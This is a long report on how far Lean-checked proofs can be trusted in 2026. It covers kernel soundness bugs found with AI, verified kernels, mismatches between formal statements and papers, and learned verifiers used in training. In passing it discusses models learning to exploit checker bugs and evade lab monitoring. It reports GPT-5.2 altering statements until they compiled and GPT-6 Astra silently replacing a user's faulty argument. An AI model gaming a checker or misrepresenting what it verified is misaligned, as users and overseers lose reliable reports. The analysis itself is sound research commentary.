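A mathematician writing an ordinary proof would not have run into the kernel bug. Lean's front end, which translates what people write into expressions for the kernel, performed the check that the kernel lacked. The exploit had to send a definition directly to the kernel, which Lean allows programs to do. Some people therefore proposed restricting such programs. De Moura opposes this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions whatever their source.

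Lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro is working to prove correct, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official version. Checking a proof with several kernels protects against a bug only if at least one of them doesn't have it. Similarly, repeated votes from one model don't help with an error that the model always misses.

### The bug hunt that followed

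The Collatz bug was the second soundness bug that the Lean developers had fixed in a week. On 22 July, they had announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because the exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means. Exporting the proof and rechecking it separately defeated the exploit. The Collatz exploit still worked after export and could get a bad proof past comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

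Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. According to Lean's August release notes, three closed soundness bugs, one closed a possible soundness bug, and two corrected mistakes not known to affect soundness. Only one of the six bugs could have made comparator accept an invalid proof when it used the official kernel alone, and Nanoda caught all six.

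Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a user. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a proved theorem. The company had used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw, which was in a low-level text-handling function outside the kernel and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

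Lean's developers consider the check marks sufficient for everyday work by an honest author. Their guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, along with deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends comparator for them. This is a sensible precaution because a system that tries enough things may find a bug without anyone intending it to.

Whether AI systems already exploit bugs in proof checkers is disputed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that a model rewarded in training for getting past a buggy formal checker will learn to exploit the bugs, and offers a wager about what will happen within a year. It also warns that a model able to defeat both the kernel and a lab's monitoring could probably fool many people. In December, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, called the concern theoretical so far, because he had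 seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

As with other verifiers, training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has happened to find it. Ordinary proofs could not trigger the known kernel bugs, so a model that writes only ordinary proofs would never have been rewarded for exploiting them, though a model that also writes programs that interact with the kernel might have been.

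### Kernels proved consistent

A bug in a kernel's code is different from a flaw in Lean's logic. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years to formalise, separates the two in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) and starts with the logic. He refers mathematicians to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. Hales thinks these translations offer some reassurance to anyone used to working with sets.

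The extra axioms assert that there are inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when set theory with infinitely many of these cardinals is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean's logic and this set theory prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which are about whole numbers and sets of them. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if Lean accepted a refutation of it and this set theory had none, the software would have to be faulty.

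The remaining task was to show that a kernel's code follows the logic. On 15 October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four kernels besides the official one, including nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche. Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the code and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

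Breitner first designed a more cautious checker, which would justify each of its steps inside a small separate logic of sets so that a bug in the checker could do no harm. It got through a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because a single proof covers the checking program, so each run doesn't need its own.

The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the definitions can be interpreted as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. No interpretation makes False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False. This argument has the same structure as the soundness proof for clauses.

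This theorem assumes that the set theory used to build the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency. Trusting the theorem also means trusting the official kernel, which checked its proof. The circularity is limited because other kernels can check the same proof. A false consistency proof would have to hit a bug in each kernel to pass them all.

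The theorem doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the supporting software it runs on, such as the library for large whole numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. This version, con-ron, is the fourth of the extra kernels. A bug in Lean's compiler probably has no exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof is unlikely to get past both kernels. Like any kernel, these two establish only that a formal statement has a proof, not that the statement is the one its author intended.

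Getting the extra assurance takes little time. Con-leche needs 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. One command now rechecks a project with every supplied kernel and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was among the checkers people used.

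### The dispute over proof objects

The Collatz episode also reopened an old argument about how to build a proof assistant. Lean stores each proof as an object, a complete expression that another program can check later. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls these objects "dead weight". Paulson created Isabelle, which follows a design that Robin Milner devised about fifty years ago. In this design the programming language lets only the kernel's functions create theorems, so nobody needs to keep a proof once the kernel has created the theorem.

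Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also failed on the Collatz disproof. He compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel contains. Isabelle/HOL starts from a small amount of logic and derives recursive data types and functions from it, outside the kernel. The derivations are laborious, but a mistake in them can't create a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug occurred. He adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from its kernel's handling of pattern matching and recursive functions. He doesn't claim that Isabelle is immune,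 and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

De Moura draws the opposite lesson about independent checkers. The false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and anyone using the current version of nanoda would have caught it. He also considers it one of the main advantages of proof objects that the kernel that checks a proof is separate from the untrusted code that builds it.

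The bug hunt, which de Moura reported two days after Paulson's post, weakens Paulson's first argument because nanoda rejected exploits that the official kernel had accepted. However, Selsam's AI system found those bugs by looking for them, and ordinary checking with nanoda hadn't revealed any of them. The hunt shows that an independent kernel can stop an attack, but not how often one has done so in practice, which is what Paulson was asking about.

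De Moura's argument is stronger for proofs by unknown authors or AI systems. Milner's design guards well against mistakes, but rechecking a proof without a stored proof object means running its author's code again. With a proof object, one can check the result in a separate process on a different machine without running that code. Volunteers did this with the Riemann hypothesis proof.

Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel has held up better, and the Lean developers are partly acting on it. While working on his first checker, Breitner built a tool that can construct any kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and prove that the result obeys the expected rules. This is close to the derivation Paulson wants. Arthur Adjedj is working on simplifying the kernel's logic and on simpler kernels. Having fewer built-in features doesn't remove every risk, because even a minimal system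 has to check definitions, which were the source of the 2015 Isabelle bug.

### Checking millions of lines

Paulson's point about memory has become more pressing as AI-written proofs have grown. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system had produced in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who runs Xena, tried to compile it on his own machine at the company's request and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. He managed to compile it only when the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

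Compiling is more work than checking. It runs the commands in the source files, many of which search for parts of the proof, while a kernel only has to read the finished expressions. Con-leche's speed on Mathlib gives a rough idea of how long the checking alone might take. The times below, apart from Mathlib's, assume that it grows in proportion to the number of lines:

| Lean project | Lines | Time for con-leche on eight threads |
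|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 100 seconds (measured) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 9 minutes |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 33 minutes |
| Proposed future libraries | 1 billion | 11 hours |

These times look manageable, but they are probably too low for AI-written code, which may need more work per line. They also leave out memory use and the time to export the proof. De Moura reports that the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. He wants a more compact binary export format, and incremental checking so that changing one file doesn't require rechecking everything.

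Shorter proofs would help as well. Pruning cut an AI-written formalisation of the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But the incentives favour longer proofs, since an AI system can produce another million lines much more easily than anyone can tidy them.

For now, the largest proofs are the hardest to check independently, and no human is likely to read them. Running out of memory does not make a kernel unsound, because the kernel has not accepted anything false. But if only a few organisations have large enough machines, everyone else has to trust their reports that the check succeeded, and formal checking was supposed to reduce this dependence on authority.

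### What repairing a checker achieves

Buzzard rejects two opposite reactions to Lean's soundness bug. Some people believe that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct. Others think that a checker with one known bug may have more, and that AI systems will exploit them, so its verdict means little. The second group overlooks what happened after the developers found the bug.

Gopinathan's short proof of False showed that the kernel was faulty, because no correct kernel can accept one. The developers traced the fault to a missing check, added it, and put the exploit into a public set of tests for future kernels. After a fix like this, anyone who has kept the old proofs can run them through the repaired kernel. Any that relied on the bug will fail, and those that pass are as trustworthy as if the bug had never existed. Rechecking matters most for false proofs of statements that people expect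 to be true, since people would have been less suspicious of a Collatz proof than of a Collatz disproof.

False acceptances are harder to detect in a learned verifier than in a proof checker. The error is clear if the verifier accepts a proof of a refuted statement, but if it accepts a flawed proof of a true theorem, an expert has to find the flaw, and experts sometimes miss one. Developers can then add the proof to the training data, but they have no missing check to restore. Retraining may teach the model to recognise that flaw in general, or only in proofs that look similar. It can also change verdicts on unrelated proofs, as when Kong and colleagues' grader began rejecting many correct ones.

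Regrading the old proofs takes little compute, but it settles much less. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 proofs that a learned verifier accepted, and 180 of them are wrong. A new verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the old one's. It flags 171 of the wrong proofs and 82 correct ones, so experts must review 253 proofs. Nine wrong proofs remain unidentified in the archive. If the new verifier instead misses half of the errors the old one missed, at least 90 remain.

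Requiring two learned verifiers to agree rejects more correct proofs than using one alone, but two working kernels for the same logic should both accept every correct proof, unless one runs out of time or memory. If two kernels disagree, at least one has a fault that somebody can look for, and de Moura asks users to report such cases. When two learned verifiers disagree, one has misjudged the proof, but this may just reflect its normal error rate.

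## Whether the checked statement is the claimed theorem

Even a perfect kernel establishes only the statement written in Lean. If that statement differs from the paper's theorem, the theorem may still be unproved. On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

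This mistake would do little harm. Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, so attempts to prove it would fail until someone noticed the zeros. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author tried to exclude zero but wrote a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is negative, so the statement would be true but cover no cases, and a one-line proof of it would pass every kernel.

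### How much there is to read

A mathematician who knows Lean can catch either mistake at a glance. But other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition changes what the theorem means. Buzzard's example is a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. It relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which doesn't yet define some of the notions the conjecture uses.

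The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement takes five lines but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These are among the more than 250,000 lines that its file imports from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

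That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false and unprovable. But adding groups to a complete list leaves it complete, so a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would not stop the proof.

Still, one person could read 5,600 lines in about a week and a half at a hundred lines an hour. The 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 65 working years at that rate, but nobody needs to read them, because the kernel checks everything except whether the statement and its definitions mean what people think they mean. A correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is about as short as Buzzard's false one.

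Errors in the lines that do need reading can be easy to miss. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a Lean translation of the textbook fact that a nonempty set of invertible matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains all the products and inverses of its members. The translation left out the word "invertible", which the textbook took for granted. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but lacks the identity. One of the three people who graded this false translation for faithfulness gave it 10 out of 10.

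### What came with OpenAI's papers

OpenAI's October release is the largest test so far of what "checked in Lean" means in practice. Buzzard says around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code. He also refers to 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and doesn't explain the difference. The papers cover only 372 problems, so the two figures may count different things, such as papers and distinct theorems.

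For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code contains neither a statement nor a proof of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. It seemed to Buzzard that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. For example, one paper claims a fully general proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive result too, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with working Lean code could easily think that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

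For many of the other papers, nobody has yet systematically compared the statements. Buzzard has no reason to think these papers would fail the comparison, which anyone can do.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers with the sign error, none of which had Lean code, less than 24 hours after the release. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), the company had warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

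Three retractions are too few to show much about the effect of Lean code, although all three papers lacked it. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean code, all three would still fall among the 55% of papers without it about one time in six. The three also share a sign error, so they are closer to a single event, which would fall in that group more than half the time.

OpenAI did not choose at random which results to formalise, so the papers with Lean code may also contain results that were easier or better understood. Errors have different consequences in the two groups too. If a written proof is wrong but Lean has proved the same theorem in another way, the theorem stands and the authors can correct the paper without withdrawing its main claim. A controlled comparison would take random papers with and without Lean code and have experts read the written proofs without knowing which papers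 had it.

### The Navier-Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that smooth solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The proof came as a written paper and a Lean formalisation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two and finds that they don't contain the same argument.

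Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean confirmed that the theorem is true, but the user's proof is still wrong.

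OpenAI's paper and its Lean version differ in subtler ways. One lemma in the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is the rate of change in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function that repeats in two directions. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The bound in the closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The paper's count is easy to check given its earlier bound on how much solving the equation can enlarge each wave. If F is split into waves with frequencies k, their size falls at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4), because F has m + 4 bounded derivatives. Solving the equation raises the exponent by 1, and taking m derivatives raises it by m, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite, as the lemma requires. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, which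 is always available because F has derivatives of every order. This gives the power −4, so the sum converges even faster.

The other mismatch is more fundamental and occurs in a later step. There, the paper bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure by citing a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations it uses to compute pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about these transforms and an inequality involving the velocity's rate of change. Its bound therefore contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

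Whether the formal theorem is true is a separate question from whether the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They dispute only that Lean has confirmed the written proof, and they explicitly make no claim about whether that proof is correct. Press coverage blurred this distinction. Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, presented the mismatches as putting the proof's validity in question.

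OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It could fairly point out that in its repository it promises only formalisations of the "results" in its papers, not line-by-line translations of the proofs. The mismatches also give no reason to think the written lemmas are false, and the one about derivatives looks harmless. But anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma or learn from its argument can't rely on the Lean verification and has to check the written version like any other paper. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid this work, because someone would have to check the translation.

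Mathematicians also disagree about whether OpenAI proved the theorem that people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for either a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations always exist or an example of a breakdown, and its official description allows an outside force to act on the fluid in the breakdown case. OpenAI's theorem answers the breakdown versions. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published result is narrower than the announcement suggested and that the company says it will not claim the prize. Even when a formal statement matches the official wording, mathematicians may still disagree about whether that wording captures the real problem.

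### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is hard in principle. A textbook might pick a polynomial p from a computer-generated list, define n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and set r = 1/(n + 1). It might then remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists.

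If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies and r is undefined. A Lean translation can still compile, because Mathlib's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and the remark becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, so Lean has checked a true statement that the textbook did not make.

A translator that always gives the right answer would have to determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if k is at least 9 and the list contains every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, no algorithm can decide this in every case. This would be true even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. With more complicated definitions, they obtain similar questions at every higher level of a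 standard hierarchy of difficulty. This is what they mean by informally calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

The proof is about a translator that must answer for every possible text, a standard human translators can't meet either. Authors normally show that an object exists before they use it, and a cautious translator could refuse to translate a definition until it had a proof of existence. It would sometimes refuse a sound definition, but it would avoid this kind of mistake. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator, but how often a good one errs on ordinary mathematics has to be measured.

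### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They counted a translation as accepted if it compiled and two language-model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The two newest models in the table had only GPT-5.2 as their judge:

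| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejections found to be real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2, with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |

With tools, GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the code was accepted for only 57.7%. People reviewed all 67 rejections and agreed with 54. So at least 27% of the compiled code stated something different from the textbook.

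One of these errors concerned a theorem about when a function has a logarithm. The theorem requires that the function map every closed loop to one that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true.

Much of the problem came from letting the model use Lean's error messages. Adding only this feedback to GPT-5.2 raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203, but the judges rejected 67 of the 149 extra translations. The model kept revising a statement until Lean accepted it, and some revisions changed the statement's meaning. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so difficulty may explain part of this drop. The pattern still resembles over-optimisation,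 in which revising for compilation makes translations less faithful.

The newest models did much better. Two AI models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed 54 rejected translations by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They found only four real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. In tests, this review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. It covered only rejected translations, so the newest models' total error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public and may have been in the models' training data, and none of the statements came from current research.

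These results also show that a rejection is less likely to be correct when the translator is better. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, just 8% of its rejections are real errors. With so many false alarms, a busy reviewer might start to ignore the judge's rejections.

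### Why rare mistakes can still matter

A low error rate in translation doesn't guarantee a low error rate among proved theorems, because a statement accidentally made easy is much more likely to be proved. Suppose a model translates 1,000 open problems into Lean, getting 990 right and making the other ten trivial by mistake. If it can prove 1% of the correct statements and all of the trivial ones, Lean will accept about ten proofs of correct statements and ten of trivial ones. About half of the accepted proofs would then not establish the intended theorem, even though 99% of the translations were correct and the kernel made no error.

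This is the base-rate problem that affects learned verifiers, and a sound kernel doesn't remove it. The numbers in the example are plausible. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. If a model wrote formal statements for all 4,000 and made 1% of them trivial, there could be 40 false successes among the real ones. Mistakes that make a statement false can only reduce the number of successes, because the system can't prove a false statement.

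The trivial cases are often easy to spot, because a one-line proof of a famous conjecture looks suspicious. A statement that is only slightly too weak is harder to notice, because its proof may still be long and difficult. Corollary 5.4, proved in place of Lech's conjecture, is an example.

### Written proofs and their Lean code

The Ramanujan Challenge, held in July and August 2026, provides some evidence on how written proofs compare with Lean code. Entrants used AI to work on ten research-level problems about formulas for constants such as π. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight of the problems, and the other two were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts graded the written proof and the code separately in the 137 final submissions for the eight problems, and judged 54 written proofs and 25 sets of code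 correct.

All the correct code was in Lean. Among submissions whose Lean code contained no unproved assumptions, experts judged 58% of the code and 49% of the written proofs correct. When the Lean code contained such assumptions, they judged none of it and only 11% of the written proofs correct. An unproved assumption in the code is therefore a useful warning that the written proof may be wrong.

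Seemingly complete Lean code is weak reassurance that the written proof is correct. About half of the written proofs that came with such code had gaps or worse, and the code itself was wrong or incomplete in 42% of these submissions. Under the grading rules, code failed if it didn't compile or if its definitions didn't match the problem.

The percentages imply about 43 submissions of this kind, of which 25 had correct code but only 21 had correct written proofs. So in at least four cases, a correct Lean proof accompanied a written proof that experts did not accept. Bastounis and colleagues warn about this situation, although the published figures don't show whether the written argument differed from the Lean one or merely left out steps.

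The link between complete Lean code and correct written proofs may mostly reflect careful entrants who did both well, since the challenge was not an experiment on the value of Lean. Entrants chose their own problems and tools, and some submitted many solutions. Submissions without any code had the highest share of correct written proofs, but 15 of those 17 came from two people. Only one reviewer judged each part of a submission.

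### Where learned judgement returns

Someone has to decide whether the formal statement matches the claim, and AI models increasingly make that decision. If a model writes or reviews the statement, the result again depends on a learned judgement, however many kernels check the proof.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues recount that other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon found serious errors. Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate formalisation in one book for which Meta reported having formalised 56% of the target statements. Brian Nugent reported that, in the algebraic geometry material, the system had proved everything already in Mathlib and failed on the rest.

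The Ramanujan Challenge also tested AI graders. Three smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrongly judged code to be correct in 23.6% of their verdicts on code. Since experts found fault with 95 of the 120 sets of code, the graders accepted about 30% of the faulty code. They accepted about 12% of the faulty written proofs. The code included computer algebra scripts as well as Lean, so the figures for code don't measure errors in judging formal statements alone. Giving the graders the results of running the code, along with summaries of the code and the written proof, halved the share of faulty code they accepted to about 15%.

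Adding a second judge may not help much either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most of those translations were probably faithful, but Gemini rejected only 17 of them, so it caught at most 17 of GPT-5.2's mistaken acceptances.

People also misjudge whether a translation is faithful. The three reviewers in the same study often disagreed, and checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One of these was false because it omitted the condition that a is no greater than b.

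Judging a statement is still a much smaller task than judging a proof. A reader has 5,600 lines of definitions to check for the classification theorem and two lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement and its definitions also stay the same during the proof search, so many people can examine them and don't have to repeat the work when the proof changes. Once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, later theorems can use it without another check. But if the definition were wrong, every theorem built on it would be about the wrong object, even though it would still be formally proved.

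Authors can also prevent a model from changing the statement while it looks for a proof. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a collection of AI-written proofs that keeps its theorem statements in a separate folder. People read the statements there, then comparator and a similar tool check that each finished proof matches its statement. If a person had first written or approved the statements, this would have blocked the revisions that made GPT-5.2's translations compile by changing their meaning.

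Lean can help with part of that approval. If two people or models formalise the same theorem independently, a prover can try to show that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs, each made up of an accepted translation and one that an expert had confirmed, and proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The other 70 were undecided because the search found no proof in the allotted time. Equivalence to an expert-confirmed version is strong evidence that a translation is correct, but two unconfirmed versions can be equivalent because both contain the same mistake.

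## Experiments that combine learned verifiers with formal checks

Several systems from 2026 combine learned verifiers with formal checks. The main difference for anyone who has to trust their results is which part makes the final decision. In some, a formal check decides and a learned model saves time. In others, the formal check only supplies training labels or evidence, and a learned model or a person decides.

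### Predicting Lean's verdict

Training a Lean prover requires checking many attempted proofs. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover that generated 1,024 proof attempts per training step. Checking them took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds, even with 64 copies of Lean running in parallel.

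The researchers therefore trained two language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, using 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked. A classifier reads an attempted proof and outputs "true" or "false". If it outputs "true", a feedback model copies the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would print. The pair accepts the proof only if the feedback model predicts no error.

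The pair matched Lean's verdict on 87.8% of 68,932 attempts by three public provers. It accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs, which implies it accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. Running on one graphics processor, it was about four times as fast as the 64 copies of Lean.

The same predictions can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on whether Lean checks the attempts they accept. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts are valid and that these error rates hold. Used alone, the pair would accept 97 valid proofs and about 1,900 invalid ones. If Lean then checked the accepted attempts, it would reject all the invalid ones, and it would run about 2,000 checks instead of 10,000. The three valid proofs that the pair rejected would be lost.

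During training, Milikic and colleagues used the predictions less cautiously. Lean and the two models started on each batch together. When the models finished, after about 90 seconds, the system kept the verdicts that Lean had already returned, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. This cut the time per step by about 31%. The table shows how many of 488 competition problems the prover then solved:

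| Source of the reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean's finished checks plus predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | not reported |

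Lean checked all the proofs counted here, so wrong predictions can't have inflated the scores. The mixed reward did about as well as the slower Lean reward, perhaps because time limits cause errors in the Lean reward too. When the researchers gave 870 timed-out proofs ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797 of them and accepted 463.

The predictions became less reliable as the prover trained on them. The classifier and feedback model together accepted 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. The classifier alone reached a false acceptance rate of 74%. A much smaller classifier ended up accepting 99.6% of invalid proofs, even though Lean supplied about a third of the verdicts in that run. The prover trained with it solved only 48.4% of the problems in one attempt, fewer than before training.

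Training the two predictors took about 730 H100 GPU-hours, and each training run that used them saved about 130 hours. The predictors would therefore save more time than they took to train after about six runs, or after more runs in a laboratory with enough CPUs to run Lean faster.

This arrangement resembles clause selection in an older prover, but Suda's clause scorer learned only from valid finished proofs, and this prover learned partly from guesses about which proofs were valid. Lean's final check still keeps false theorems out of the results, but how strict it is depends on its settings. Milikic and colleagues allowed proofs to use `native_decide`, a command that makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

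### Voting on an answer for Lean to prove

A formal check can also decide the reward for solutions written in prose if the problem has a short answer. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 competition problems without using the answer key. The model being trained writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models translate the problem and this answer into a Lean statement, check the translation, and search for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0.

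If the search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, but the translation or the search may also have failed. In one run, the search found no proof for 47% of problems at the start and 29% at the end. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% on nine benchmarks when the most common answer to these problems was rewarded anyway, compared with 43.2% when these problems earned no reward.

Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback that gives solutions with the most common answer a reward near zero and rewards the others according to how much they agree with one another. Let α be the share of solutions with the most common answer. For each remaining solution, let z be the fraction of the other remaining solutions that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of z. Its reward is α(z − z̄). Each solution with the most common answer gets −0.01α, and a small constant added to every reward makes the rewards sum to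 zero.

Suppose five solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. Then z is 1/2 for each solution that gives 15 and 0 for the one that gives 9, so z̄ is 1/3. Each solution that gives 15 gets about 0.11, the one that gives 9 gets about −0.20, and each one that gives 12 gets almost zero.

The fallback can therefore reward the second most common answer, which Lean has not tested. Training rescales the rewards within each group, so the small reward of 0.11 becomes about 1.2 for each answer of 15. Each answer of 12 would have received about 0.8 after rescaling if Lean had proved it. If 12 was right and the search ran out of time, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

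In practice, the fallback seems to have helped more than it hurt. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% with it, the same as when it trained on the answer key and slightly more than when unproved answers earned no reward. The two other models tested also came within half a point of their results with the answer key.

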